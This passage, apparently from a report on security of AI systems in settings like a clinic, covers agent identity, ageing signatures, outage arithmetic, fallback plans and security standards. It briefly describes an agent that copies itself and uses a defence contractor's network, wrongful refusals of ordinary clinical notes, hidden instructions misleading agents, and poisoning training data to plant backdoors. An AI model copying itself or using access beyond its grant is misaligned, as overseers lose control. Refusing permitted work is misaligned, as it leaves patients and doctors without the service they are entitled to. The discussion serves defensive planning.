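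Stronger technical evidence would have mattered if Air Canada had said that Moffatt faked the screenshot. Kodathala's gateway attaches a square barcode to each message it accepts, as a receipt that people can still check after compressing the image or photographing the screen. On average, 94% of the receipts passed the check across eight ways of sending them. But the barcode contains a shared-key code, so a customer without the key would have to ask the company to check it. A conversation signed by both sides, as in *VCT*, would let the customer prove to a tribunal what the chatbot said without the company's help.

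### Which copy did it?

A log entry has to name whoever acted, but it isn't obvious what to name when an AI agent acts. The vendor may run forty copies of the clinic's assistant at once from the same weights, and each copy may start helpers that exist for a minute. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and works with agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

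Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal who can be held liable. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent directly.

Signatures can provide much of the thin kind. Under the Chinese registration system, an agent's credential can lead to a person, and He and colleagues add that the agent's own signature can tie each action to the agent. Even if all forty copies share one key, the signature still identifies the right clinic. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

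A shared key hides which of the forty copies acted, and the clinic needs to know that to find the cause. One copy may have read a forged letter that the others never saw. If the log names each copy separately and records which copy started which helper, investigators can trace a helper's actions back to a copy even after the helper has gone. Telling the copies apart matters much less if the fault is in the weights, because all forty are liable to make the same mistake and revoking one copy's key would leave the rest running.

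For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by people and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate. The AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Corporations that shared control carelessly would lose their assets and disappear.

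This predicts how agents will respond to incentives, and it assumes they plan ahead and value what they own. A thief can also copy the certificate like any other key, and a hidden instruction can mislead an AI that is entitled to use it. A corporation with few assets could cause far more harm than it could pay for. The clinic's patient wants compensation from someone with money or insurance, and the thin kind of identity is enough for that.

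### Signatures age

A clinic may need to prove who approved a treatment decades later, and a signature is good evidence only while nobody can forge it. RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes still in use, shows how that can change. An RSA public key contains a number

n = p × q

where *p* and *q* are large secret primes. Anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *n* can work out the secret key and sign as its owner. Longer keys are harder to factor, and for many years 1,024 bits was a common length.

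In September 2026, a team at the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, in about three weeks with software that an AI system built and ran. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $400,000. An 896-bit number was factored later that month. Both efforts used a known method, and the AI sped up the engineering. On the same basis, the paper estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million, so it treats keys of that length as already vulnerable to ordinary computers.

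The same paper puts current 2,048-bit keys, by contrast, about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers, and *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a break. It also reports that Anthropic used AI to improve attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, without endangering any system in use. A newer scheme is therefore not necessarily safer for old records.

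Someone who factors a 1,024-bit key today can also sign a consent form, date it 2008, and have it pass the same check as a genuine one. Few people would spend $30 million to do this. But as the price falls, the person who signed in 2008 can more plausibly claim that the signature is a forgery, and the clinic loses its proof even if nobody has forged anything.

The clinic can prevent this by having an independent service re-sign the record before the old signature scheme becomes weak. The service adds the current date to the record and its original signature, then signs all of it with a stronger scheme. This shows that the original signature existed when forging it was not feasible. The clinic has to repeat the process whenever the newer scheme begins to weaken, for as long as anyone might dispute the record.

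## Availability of AI services

A signed record may help the clinic in a dispute years later, but the doctor also needs the assistant to work when the first patient arrives this morning. Engineers usually measure availability as a share of time:

availability = time up / (time up + time down)

They can also calculate it from two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the service typically runs before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then takes to come back:

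availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Halving the repair time therefore improves availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures.

A service with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That could mean one lost working day or 105 five-minute interruptions. Doctors can wait out a five-minute interruption, but an agent that works unattended for hours might cope better with the single lost day if every interruption forces it to restart its task.

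The clinic's assistant also depends on several services at once. Suppose the clinic's internet connection, login system and records program and the vendor's servers are each available 99.9% of the time. The model is available 99.46% of the time, the figure that Anthropic (2026) gave in late August for the API of its Claude models. If the five fail independently, the assistant's availability is

0.999⁴ × 0.9946 ≈ 0.9906

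That is about 82 hours of downtime a year, of which the least available part accounts for only 47. The total would be lower if the outages tended to coincide, but the assistant would still be down for at least as long as that part.

### What the providers report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish uptime percentages on their status pages. The last column below converts each percentage to hours per year, assuming it stays the same.

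| Service | Period | Reported uptime | Hours down per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 103 |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 56 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 73 |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 47 |
| ChatGPT, all 16 parts | Not stated | 99.26% | 65 |
| ChatGPT, conversations only | Not stated | 99.95% | 4 |
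| OpenAI APIs, all 14 parts | Not stated | 99.97% | 3 |

The earlier Claude figures come from a June version of the status page by Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT as a whole is 99.26%, lower than for any of its 16 parts, the worst of which is at 99.55%. The parts' shortfalls from 100% add up to about 0.80 percentage points, close to the 0.74 for the whole, so OpenAI probably counts ChatGPT as down whenever any part of it is. Someone who only chats would notice far less downtime than the overall figure suggests. OpenAI warns that it averages over all subscription levels, models and types of error, so an individual customer's availability may differ.

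Incident reports allow a separate calculation. OpenAI (2026) published reports on these five incidents in July 2026:

| Date | Minutes affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | 40 | A routing change by OpenAI sent web traffic to too few machines |
| 19 July | 57 | Cloud maintenance reduced the capacity of one of OpenAI's internal services |
| 21 July | 32 | A supplier's unintended maintenance disrupted OpenAI's login database |
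| 23 July | 402 | A supplier's network maintenance failed, then its automatic protection against attacks disrupted OpenAI's traffic again |
| 25 July | 85 | OpenAI applied an incompatible configuration |

The total is 616 minutes, or about 10.3 hours. The mean time to repair was therefore about 2.1 hours. July has 744 hours, which leaves an average of 147 hours of normal running per failure:

147 / (147 + 2.1) ≈ 0.986

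Availability for the month was 98.6% if every affected minute counts as a complete outage, but OpenAI said that only some users had errors. If one request in ten failed during the affected minutes and traffic was steady, 99.86% of the month's requests succeeded.

The incidents also affected people unequally. On 21 July, users who were already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, while others couldn't access it. The failure on 23 July lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. in California and would have disrupted most of a working day there. The one on 25 July happened before dawn in California, but in the afternoon in India. A clinic should therefore measure availability only over the hours when it is open.

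Login systems and other identity checks were involved in three of the five failures, and in another on 19 August, when OpenAI applied two incompatible authentication settings. Authentication keeps unauthorized users out, but it is also another component that must work before anyone can use the service.

Outside trackers measure availability differently from Anthropic. In October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* reported 85.33% uptime for Claude over 90 days. It lists a "major" incident that lasted six days and four hours. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), that fault affected pages and reports that show customers their usage, and Anthropic said core functions still worked. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) shows at least one open incident during 51% of the hours in June. Anthropic's 99.36% uptime figure for claude.ai covers a period that includes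 all of June, so most of those hours can't have been complete outages.

User reports are no more consistent. For 23 July, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* recorded a 30-minute disruption, whereas OpenAI's figure was six hours and 42 minutes. For 25 July, it recorded more than three hours, whereas OpenAI's figure was 85 minutes. IsDown's *Claude vs ChatGPT* adds that a company may list more incidents because it is more open about them, not because its service is worse. The tables above are therefore a poor basis for choosing between Claude and ChatGPT. The clinic can get a better figure by having its own software send a test request every minute and record the failures.

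### Three services down at once

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all failed. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's main failure lasted from 14:43 to 15:17, Claude recovered by 16:16, and some of Grok's services were out for about three and a half hours. All three therefore had problems at once for at least 34 minutes.

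OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". The phrase suggests that a rival may have been renting machines there, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a shared cause. According to CircleID, the status systems of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare showed no major failure at the time. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

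The usual arithmetic makes such a morning look almost impossible. If claude.ai is down 0.64% of the time, ChatGPT 0.74% and Grok, say, 1%, and the three fail independently, all of them should be down together for

0.0064 × 0.0074 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000005

of the time. This is about 15 seconds a year, so 34 minutes would use up more than a century's worth.

One morning is too little data to establish how often the services fail together, and they can do so without sharing equipment. Engineers may change settings mostly during working hours, when traffic is also heaviest, so outages may cluster then. If all outages fell at random within the same third of the year's hours, the three services would be down together nine times as long as if outages were spread over the whole year, or a little over two minutes a year.

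Suppliers may also depend on the same vendor. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) quotes Anthropic confirming that a third-party vendor caused a Claude outage of about three hours in November 2025. A backup service that relied on that vendor might have failed too. When one chatbot fails, its users also turn to others, which could overwhelm a rival with little spare capacity. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that activity rose at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot during a ChatGPT outage in June 2026. Nothing published shows that extra traffic contributed to ChatGPT's failure on 3 September, which OpenAI attributed to a routing error, although ChatGPT was the last service to fail that day, which would fit this pattern.

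A customer with two suppliers can allow for all this by replacing the independence assumption with an estimate:

share of time both are down = U × c

where *U* is the share of time the first supplier is down and *c* is the chance that the second is down at those times. Suppose each supplier is down 0.5% of the time. With one supplier, the customer loses about 44 hours a year. With two independent ones, *c* is also 0.5% and the loss is 13 minutes. If *c* is 10%, the loss is 4.4 hours. The second supplier still removes nine tenths of the downtime, but the remainder is 20 times what the independence assumption predicts.

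The improvement is smaller for the clinic because the internet connection, the logins, the records program and the vendor's servers still have no backup. A second supplier with *c* at 10% would reduce the assistant's downtime from 82 hours a year to about 40.

Whether a backup works also depends on which of a company's services it uses. OpenAI's notices on 3 September named ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but not the API through which other companies' software reaches its models. A vendor that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may have kept its service running that morning, while a doctor who opened ChatGPT instead would have had no working backup.

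### Failures that uptime misses

A service can answer every request and still fail its users. For example, an overloaded provider might pass a clinic's requests to a smaller model without telling the clinic. An uptime monitor would record these requests as successes, but the clinic has test results only for the larger model. To notice the change, the clinic would need checks like those that detect a substituted model.

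The assistant may also lose access to documents. On 20 August, Anthropic reported errors in the connections between claude.ai and Google's documents and spreadsheets, but said core functionality was not affected. For the clinic, however, reading the patient's record is a core function. If the records program fails to respond and the assistant writes the letter anyway, the letter may look complete but omit the penicillin allergy. The vendor can prevent this by making the assistant stop, or display a clear warning, whenever a required document doesn't arrive.

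Outages can also cause users to lose work. During an outage on 29 September, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) warned that some messages sent over about an hour might not have been saved. A doctor who dictated notes to an assistant during that hour could have lost them even if it had seemed to work.

Usage limits can cut some customers off while the service runs normally for everyone else, and sometimes they are applied by mistake. On the night of 2 June, OpenAI's systems rejected Codex requests as "too many requests", although the users had not exceeded their limits. In March, Codex had used up customers' allowances too quickly, according to IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026). In October, Anthropic's systems paused some organisations after wrongly treating them as having reached their spending limits, according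 to Pingoru. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI suspended by mistake. A customer who is locked out has no service, but this hardly changes the provider's average availability.

Wrongful refusals also reduce availability. A model trained to avoid helping with drug misuse may decline to write an ordinary note about a patient's opioids. The request still technically succeeds, because the model returned an answer. Finally, a provider may retire a model. If a clinic's vendor has tested only that model, it has no evidence about how the replacement handles doses, even if the replacement is better on average.

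A customer can include these failures by counting useful answers instead of hours. If a service is up 99.95% of the time, wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests and omits a needed document from 1% of the rest, the share of useful answers is

0.9995 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

About one consultation in 50 goes wrong, although the status page implies one in 2,000. Measuring the actual failure rate takes more work than measuring uptime, because somebody has to judge the refusals and check the answers.

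### Exhausting resources and triggering safeguards

The companies did not attribute any of these outages to an attack, but a security assessment still has to consider deliberate attempts to make the service fail. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker uses up a resource the service needs, often by sending requests from many computers at once.

Language models are exposed to a variant of this attack because some requests take much more computation than others. Suppose a service can produce 100,000 tokens a second, enough for 200 ordinary answers of 500 tokens each. Five requests a second that each lead to 20,000 tokens of output would occupy the whole service, and a limit on the number of requests wouldn't stop them. Agents add to the problem, since one message can start a long series of searches and tool calls. If the vendor automatically rents more computers to keep up, the service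 stays available but the vendor gets a large bill.

Providers can limit the tokens, time and money that each account or task may use, and reserve some capacity for urgent work. These limits also restrict legitimate users with unusually large jobs. Automatic defences can also go wrong, as on 23 July, when protection against denial-of-service attacks prolonged OpenAI's outage.

An attacker can also use a safeguard to block access for the people it protects. An old example is entering wrong passwords for a doctor's account until the login system locks the doctor out. With an AI assistant, the attacker might send the clinic a document containing text that triggers the safety filter. If the assistant then refuses to summarise any of the patient's file, the doctor cannot get the summary, even though nobody has changed the model or flooded the service.

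The filter should stay, but the assistant can set aside the document that triggers it and summarise the rest, with a warning that names the missing document. A member of staff can then read that document directly. This limits the damage to one letter, provided the doctor heeds the warning.

### Two meanings of "availability attack"

Machine learning researchers often use "availability attack" in a different sense, to mean an attack that makes a model less accurate on inputs in general, usually by poisoning its training data. They contrast it with an "integrity attack", such as a backdoor, which causes particular errors and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. The organisers of Poison Fountain are attempting an availability attack in this sense, since they hope to make models worse overall.

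In classical security, both would count as a loss of integrity, because in each case someone has changed the model without authority. The poisoned model may still answer every request immediately. But the machine-learning usage makes some sense, because Avižienis and colleagues defined availability as readiness for correct service, and a spam filter that misjudges half of all messages hardly meets that definition.

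The clinic should still ask what a vendor means by "availability attacks". Spare servers protect against an outage, but if they all run the same poisoned weights, they will all give the same poor answers. Protecting against general poisoning requires controlling the training data and testing accuracy. A vendor that offers 99.99% uptime as proof of resistance to "availability attacks" may have addressed only outages.

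### Depending on the service

Availability is easier for customers to check than most security properties. A clinic that uses an AI assistant to write up consultations can't see whether the vendor's staff have read them, but it knows when the assistant stops working. If the assistant has rarely failed, the clinic has some reason to rely on it and will probably change its own practices. It may book shorter appointments, employ fewer typists and stop training new doctors to take full notes.

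These changes make each outage worse. Total harm is roughly

hours of downtime × harm per hour

Raising a service's availability from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the downtime, but the total harm still rises if staff become so dependent on the service that each remaining hour of downtime does more than ten times as much damage. Uptime figures don't measure the damage per hour, which depends on what the clinic has given up. High availability can also hide the loss of skill, because staff seldom have to work without the assistant.

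An outage can also weaken other protections. A doctor with a full waiting room might paste a patient's history into a personal chatbot account, which breaches confidentiality, or borrow a colleague's login that still works, which makes the record of who did what unreliable. Staff are more likely to use such workarounds if the clinic has no approved alternative.

### Fallback plans

A fallback plan says what people and software will do when the usual service fails. The clinic's plan might have these stages:

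| Fallback | Helps when | Does not help when |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | One model is failing | The provider's login system or network is down |
| A second provider | The first provider is down | Both fail, or the clinic's own connection does |
| A small model on the clinic's computer | The internet or all outside providers are down | The clinic loses power, or the task is too hard for the model |
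| Handwritten or typed notes | No AI system works | Staff can't find the forms or no longer know the procedure |

Public incident records suggest that switching to another model from the same provider can help during some failures. In a Claude outage that began at 15:08 UTC on 5 June, Anthropic recorded separate recovery times for five models. Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, while Opus 4.7 took two hours and four minutes. A customer who could switch from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would have saved more than an hour and a half. Such a switch would not have helped during OpenAI's failure of 25 July, when one faulty configuration disrupted ChatGPT, the API and Codex together.

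Providers use fallbacks too. On 19 July, OpenAI's engineers redirected traffic away from the affected region, and service began to recover 38 minutes after the failure started. This is evidence that spare capacity in other regions helps, but the engineers had to find the fault before they could use it. The accounts of 3 September don't cover how customers with a second supplier fared, so the case for having one rests mainly on arithmetic and on the differences between the companies' outages.

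The clinic's software should not rely on the provider's status page to decide when to switch models. On 19 August, according to Outage.Report, OpenAI acknowledged a ChatGPT failure 39 minutes after users began to report it. By OpenAI's account, the failure had ended about 15 minutes before the acknowledgement. On 14 August, some people could not open Claude's status page because of an invalid security certificate. The software can instead switch when its own test requests fail several times in a row. Requiring several failures also prevents it from switching after a single error.

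A backup has to meet the same requirements as the main service. A backup model needs its own tests on doses, and a backup provider needs a contract that protects patients' data. Some functions should have no automatic fallback. If the allergy check is down, for example, the assistant should hold the prescription for a doctor instead of sending it unchecked.

The clinic can test its plan by switching off the assistant on a quiet afternoon, timing how long staff take to change over, counting the consultations they complete, and comparing the backup notes with recordings. The test also gives doctors practice in writing notes themselves. A clinic that repeats it every few months will learn how much harm an outage would do, which the provider can't measure for it.

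## How standards and laws measure and require these properties

A clinic can test availability directly by switching off its AI assistant to see how staff cope. Assessors often examine controls instead, which are the measures an organisation takes to protect a property. For example, the clinic's policy may say that only staff who are treating a patient may open that patient's record. An assessor can examine this control on paper by reading the policy, or in operation by trying twenty staff accounts to see whether the records program enforces it. To test confidentiality directly, the clinic has to let skilled testers try to get at a record by any route, including through the assistant.

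These examinations can produce different results. The clinic may have an excellent policy that nobody has built into the software, or the records program may deny a receptionist access to a record that the assistant will read out. Testing under attack comes closest to measuring what patients care about. But testers who fail to get a record have shown only that their attempts didn't work, so the clinic needs to know what they tried. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks on AI systems, and on agents in particular, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A buyer can use shared terms like these to compare what two vendors' testers attempted.

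Ekeh's *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems* compared the public documentation of eight language-model systems with a list of security requirements. Each system met less than 40% of them. When Ekeh repeated the assessment with suitable controls applied, each met at least 61%. The method checks how many requirements the controls cover and doesn't involve attacking the system. Some of the eight, such as Pythia, are models that anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model supplies the logins and logs, so a low score for its documentation is weak evidence about the security of any particular installation.

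Test results also go out of date. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A clinic has a simpler reason to repeat its tests, because the vendor keeps changing the assistant.

### The measures in ISO/IEC 25023

ISO/IEC 25023, an international standard for measuring software quality, expresses most of these properties as proportions. Karnouskos, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents*, went through its measures to see which suit software agents that control industrial equipment, and found some of them a poor fit. These are the main ones for the five properties:

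| Property | Measure | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Data integrity | Data items still uncorrupted, out of those that need protection |
| Integrity | Internal data corruption prevention | Prevention methods in use, out of those available and recommended |
| Confidentiality | Access controllability | Items that open only with proper authorisation, out of those that need access control |
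| Non-repudiation | Digital signature usage | Events recorded with a digital signature or similar method, out of the relevant events |
| Authentication | Authentication mechanism sufficiency | Mechanisms in place, out of those required |
| Authentication | Authentication rules conformity | Rules in force, out of those specified |
| Availability | System availability | Time running, out of scheduled operating time |

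The standard classifies availability under reliability instead of security, and uses the term "authenticity" for authentication. It also has measures for encryption, one common type of programming error, and keeping logs.

Data integrity, access controllability and system availability describe the condition of the system. The other measures in the table count controls, so a clinic could score 100% on them with controls that don't work well. System availability counts only scheduled hours, so a service that shuts down every night for planned maintenance can still score 100%.

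A proportion summarizes the risk of accidents better than the risk of attacks, because an attacker can choose the unprotected case. If nine of the ten ways into the clinic's system require a passkey, authentication mechanism sufficiency is 90%, but the attacker will use the tenth. Even if the system scored 100%, a thief with stolen credentials, like those used at Binance, might still get in.

### A training set that is 99.99975% intact

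Suppose a developer approves a training set of 100 million documents, and an intruder then replaces 250 of them. The data integrity measure is

(100,000,000 − 250) / 100,000,000 = 0.9999975

or 99.99975%. This looks excellent, but the model may still contain a backdoor, since about 250 planted documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Suppose instead that a faulty disk garbles 10,000 documents at random. The score falls to 99.99%, although the damage is probably much smaller because the garbled documents don't share a trigger. The measure therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order. If the attacker had put the 250 documents on the web before the developer collected them, no document would have changed since approval, and the score would be 100%.

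Spot checks would not help much. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of reading a planted one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.2 million, and would also have to recognise the planted document. Software that compares every document's hash with the approved list would find all 250 replacements. The developer should therefore treat any result below 100%, however close, as a reason to investigate.

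The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) suggests checking integrity without percentages, by comparing the model's hash with the original before each run, watching for unusual behaviour, and keeping a detailed history of changes. It gives the usual formula for availability, but for confidentiality it only lists aspects to consider, including ethics and regulatory compliance. Its security section leaves out authentication and non-repudiation.

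### NIST's frameworks and overlays

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and covers much more than security. It describes security mainly in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, has no separate heading for authentication or non-repudiation, and refers organisations to NIST's general security guidance. Each organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept. The framework has kept its name so far, although the White House ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Existing legal definitions have not changed for now, and on 30 September NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) still listed the AI Risk Management Framework.

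*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, is more specific. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework includes outcomes for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and for managing identities and credentials. One sample entry in the profile advises organisations to give each AI system its own traceable credentials so that they can track what it does. This supports authentication and provides part of the evidence for non-repudiation.

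NIST planned to publish a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. It held a workshop in January and more sessions in the spring. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the January themes.

NIST has also not decided how the profile will help organisations set priorities. *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of NIST slides from April, lists four options: keep the draft's three priority levels but define them better, add a fourth level for work that should come first, rate each outcome by how much AI changes the usual security practice, or drop priorities altogether. Ratings under the third option would be easy to misread. In NIST's sample, managing credentials for AI systems is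 rated "minimal", meaning that AI changes the practice little, but a manager could take it to mean that credentials hardly matter.

NIST is also writing control overlays for AI, which are selections from its catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular kinds of system. The catalogue has controls for all five properties, including one named non-repudiation. US federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to most of their systems, but the AI overlays are guidelines. NIST planned to release an overview and four volumes (on predictive AI, generative AI, secure development and agents) between 2026 and early 2027. In April it was drafting the overview and the volume on predictive AI. The volumes on generative AI and agents would apply to the clinic's assistant, because it generates text and acts through tools.

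The overlays let an organisation leave controls out, but it must first describe how it uses AI, assess the risks, choose and adapt controls to match, and look for risks that no control covers. The method assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and a stated risk tolerance, but a small clinic may have neither.

### ETSI's baseline and the EU AI Act

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has a shorter list, with its requirements grouped under 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification and has since made it a European Standard, EN 304 223. Neither version is binding unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Estonia's catalogue entry for the European Standard, valid there from 31 December 2025, names no directive or regulation that it supports, so following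 the standard doesn't appear to give a company a formal presumption of compliance with EU law.

The EU AI Act does bind. It sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must use training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and build systems that record events automatically. For the five properties, the two instruments compare as follows:

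| Property | ETSI | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Hashes for model components shared with others; records of where public training data came from | Measures against poisoning and manipulated inputs, where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Protection for sensitive data; proportionate protection for confidential weights | Measures against attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate |
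| Authentication | Access control; tools to authenticate models and data | No separate duty |
| Non-repudiation | Logs of system and user actions, with no duty to sign them | Automatic logs, with no duty to sign them |
| Availability | A tested recovery plan; controls on use of the API | Resilience to faults, for example through backups; no uptime target |

Under both instruments, a company can meet its logging duty with records that its own administrators could alter, which fall short of non-repudiation.

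The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports that the rules for high-risk systems start in 2027 or 2028, depending on the type. Negotiators wanted the necessary standards to be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A company can hardly prove that its security is "appropriate" until standards define what that means. A separate duty to protect the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

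Companies can avoid these duties under the Act mainly when their systems are not classified as high-risk. An assistant that only writes up consultations may not count as high-risk, in which case the duties would not apply to it. ETSI gives operators more discretion, telling them to choose controls for the risks they identify based on cost and other considerations, in line with their own tolerance for risk. An operator may use a poorly secured model, for example because no other supplier exists, but must justify the decision in writing, add controls to reduce the risk and share the documentation with users.

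Sector regulators can also apply pressure through examinations. In November, the US bank regulator OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The framework covers subjects including cybersecurity, operational resilience, testing and auditability, and sorts AI uses into tiers by risk. Banks have good reason to prepare for examiners' questions, even though the framework is not itself a law.

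### Common lists and paperwork

A common list of requirements lets a clinic compare vendors' answers to the same questions, whereas each vendor's own brochure would mention only its strengths. A list also helps people remember things they would otherwise forget. For example, ETSI covers how a vendor disposes of a model it no longer uses and whether it recorded the address and date of every web page it collected, which few clinics would think to ask about.

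ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents its standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system. Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. Developers "shall" release hashes for the model components they share, and anyone can check whether they have. They "shall" also design systems to withstand attacks, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks or how to judge whether a system withstands them. It requires security testing before release but only recommends independent testers, so a vendor can test its own product and still conform.

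The main complaint about such lists is that they reward paperwork. A score can rise without the system improving, as Karnouskos and colleagues noticed with a compatibility measure in ISO/IEC 25023. An interface that supports one data protocol extremely well may score badly, and adding protocols raises the score without showing that any works well.

The same thing can happen with security. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 events in the assistant's log have digital signatures, so digital signature usage is 90%. The other 100 are doctors' approvals of prescriptions, the events most likely to be disputed. The vendor then logs 9,000 routine status messages, signs them all and counts them as relevant. The measure rises to 99% (9,900 out of 10,000), but the clinic still can't prove who approved a prescription.

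Dropping the list would not solve this, because a vendor without one might sign nothing. The clinic can ask for the items behind the percentage, particularly the ones that failed. It can also give more weight to requirements that an outsider can check than to those a vendor can meet by writing a document. Paperwork is still useful when it makes a later check possible, as a published hash does.

### Do certified systems fail less often?

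There is too little experience with the newest instruments to answer this question yet. The EU's duties for high-risk systems haven't started to apply, the Cyber AI Profile is a draft, and ETSI's European Standard is about a year old. For older products, Anderson's examples show that certified hardware can break in use, but not how often it does.

A fair comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose that 4% of uncertified systems have a serious failure each year and that certification halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 systems of each kind for a year. They would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification, which would make certificates look more effective than they are. Good logging could bias the result the other way, because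 companies that keep thorough logs will notice failures that others miss.

The reporting systems that could supply such data are still under discussion. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas for future work. The clinic can learn from a certificate which requirements an assessor checked, but until companies report failures in a comparable way, it has to judge for itself how much those checks reduce the risk.

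## When a security property does not fit a particular system

A product can score well on a security property that its users don't need. Translation software that runs on a phone without an internet connection has no user accounts, so a buyer learns nothing from its authentication score. A strict login would be a reason not to use an anonymous crisis service.

### A test of fit

Four questions help to decide whether a property from a general list is a ground for relying on a particular system:

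1. What would the property protect here?
2. Against whom?
3. Can someone state it for particular parts of this system?
4. Would meeting it change whether a person should rely on the system?

Integrity matters for the offline translator because a traveller could misread a warning on a medicine label if somebody, such as a website offering altered copies, tampered with the weights. For this system, integrity means that the phone refuses to load any weights file that differs from the one the publisher signed, which a tester can verify. The traveller should prefer a translator that refuses altered files to an otherwise identical one that doesn't, while someone who translates song lyrics for fun has little reason to care. Whether a security property fits therefore depends on the use as well as the system.

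Kim and colleagues identify seven design aspects that help in listing an AI agent's parts: the outside data it reads, the sensitive data it can reach, who sets its sequence of steps, what actions it can take, its memory, its tools and its user interface. The translator has no tools and keeps no memory between sessions, so requirements about those do not apply.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) uses a similar first step. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, such as fairness, reliability and data protection, and grades the damage that a failure in each could cause as low, medium or high. Assessors may skip a dimension graded low. Reliability can never be graded low, because if a system's errors did no damage, its developer could replace it with a program that gives random answers. But the guideline puts integrity and availability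 in a single risk area. The two differ for the translator, because tampering could mislead the traveller but there is no server for an attacker to overload. It is safer to apply the test to one property and one part of the system at a time.

### Properties with nothing to protect

User authentication would protect nothing in the translator, because the software keeps no accounts and the phone's lock already keeps strangers out. Keeping the weights secret is equally pointless once the developer has published them. Publication even helps users, because outsiders can test the model and existing copies keep working if the developer goes out of business.

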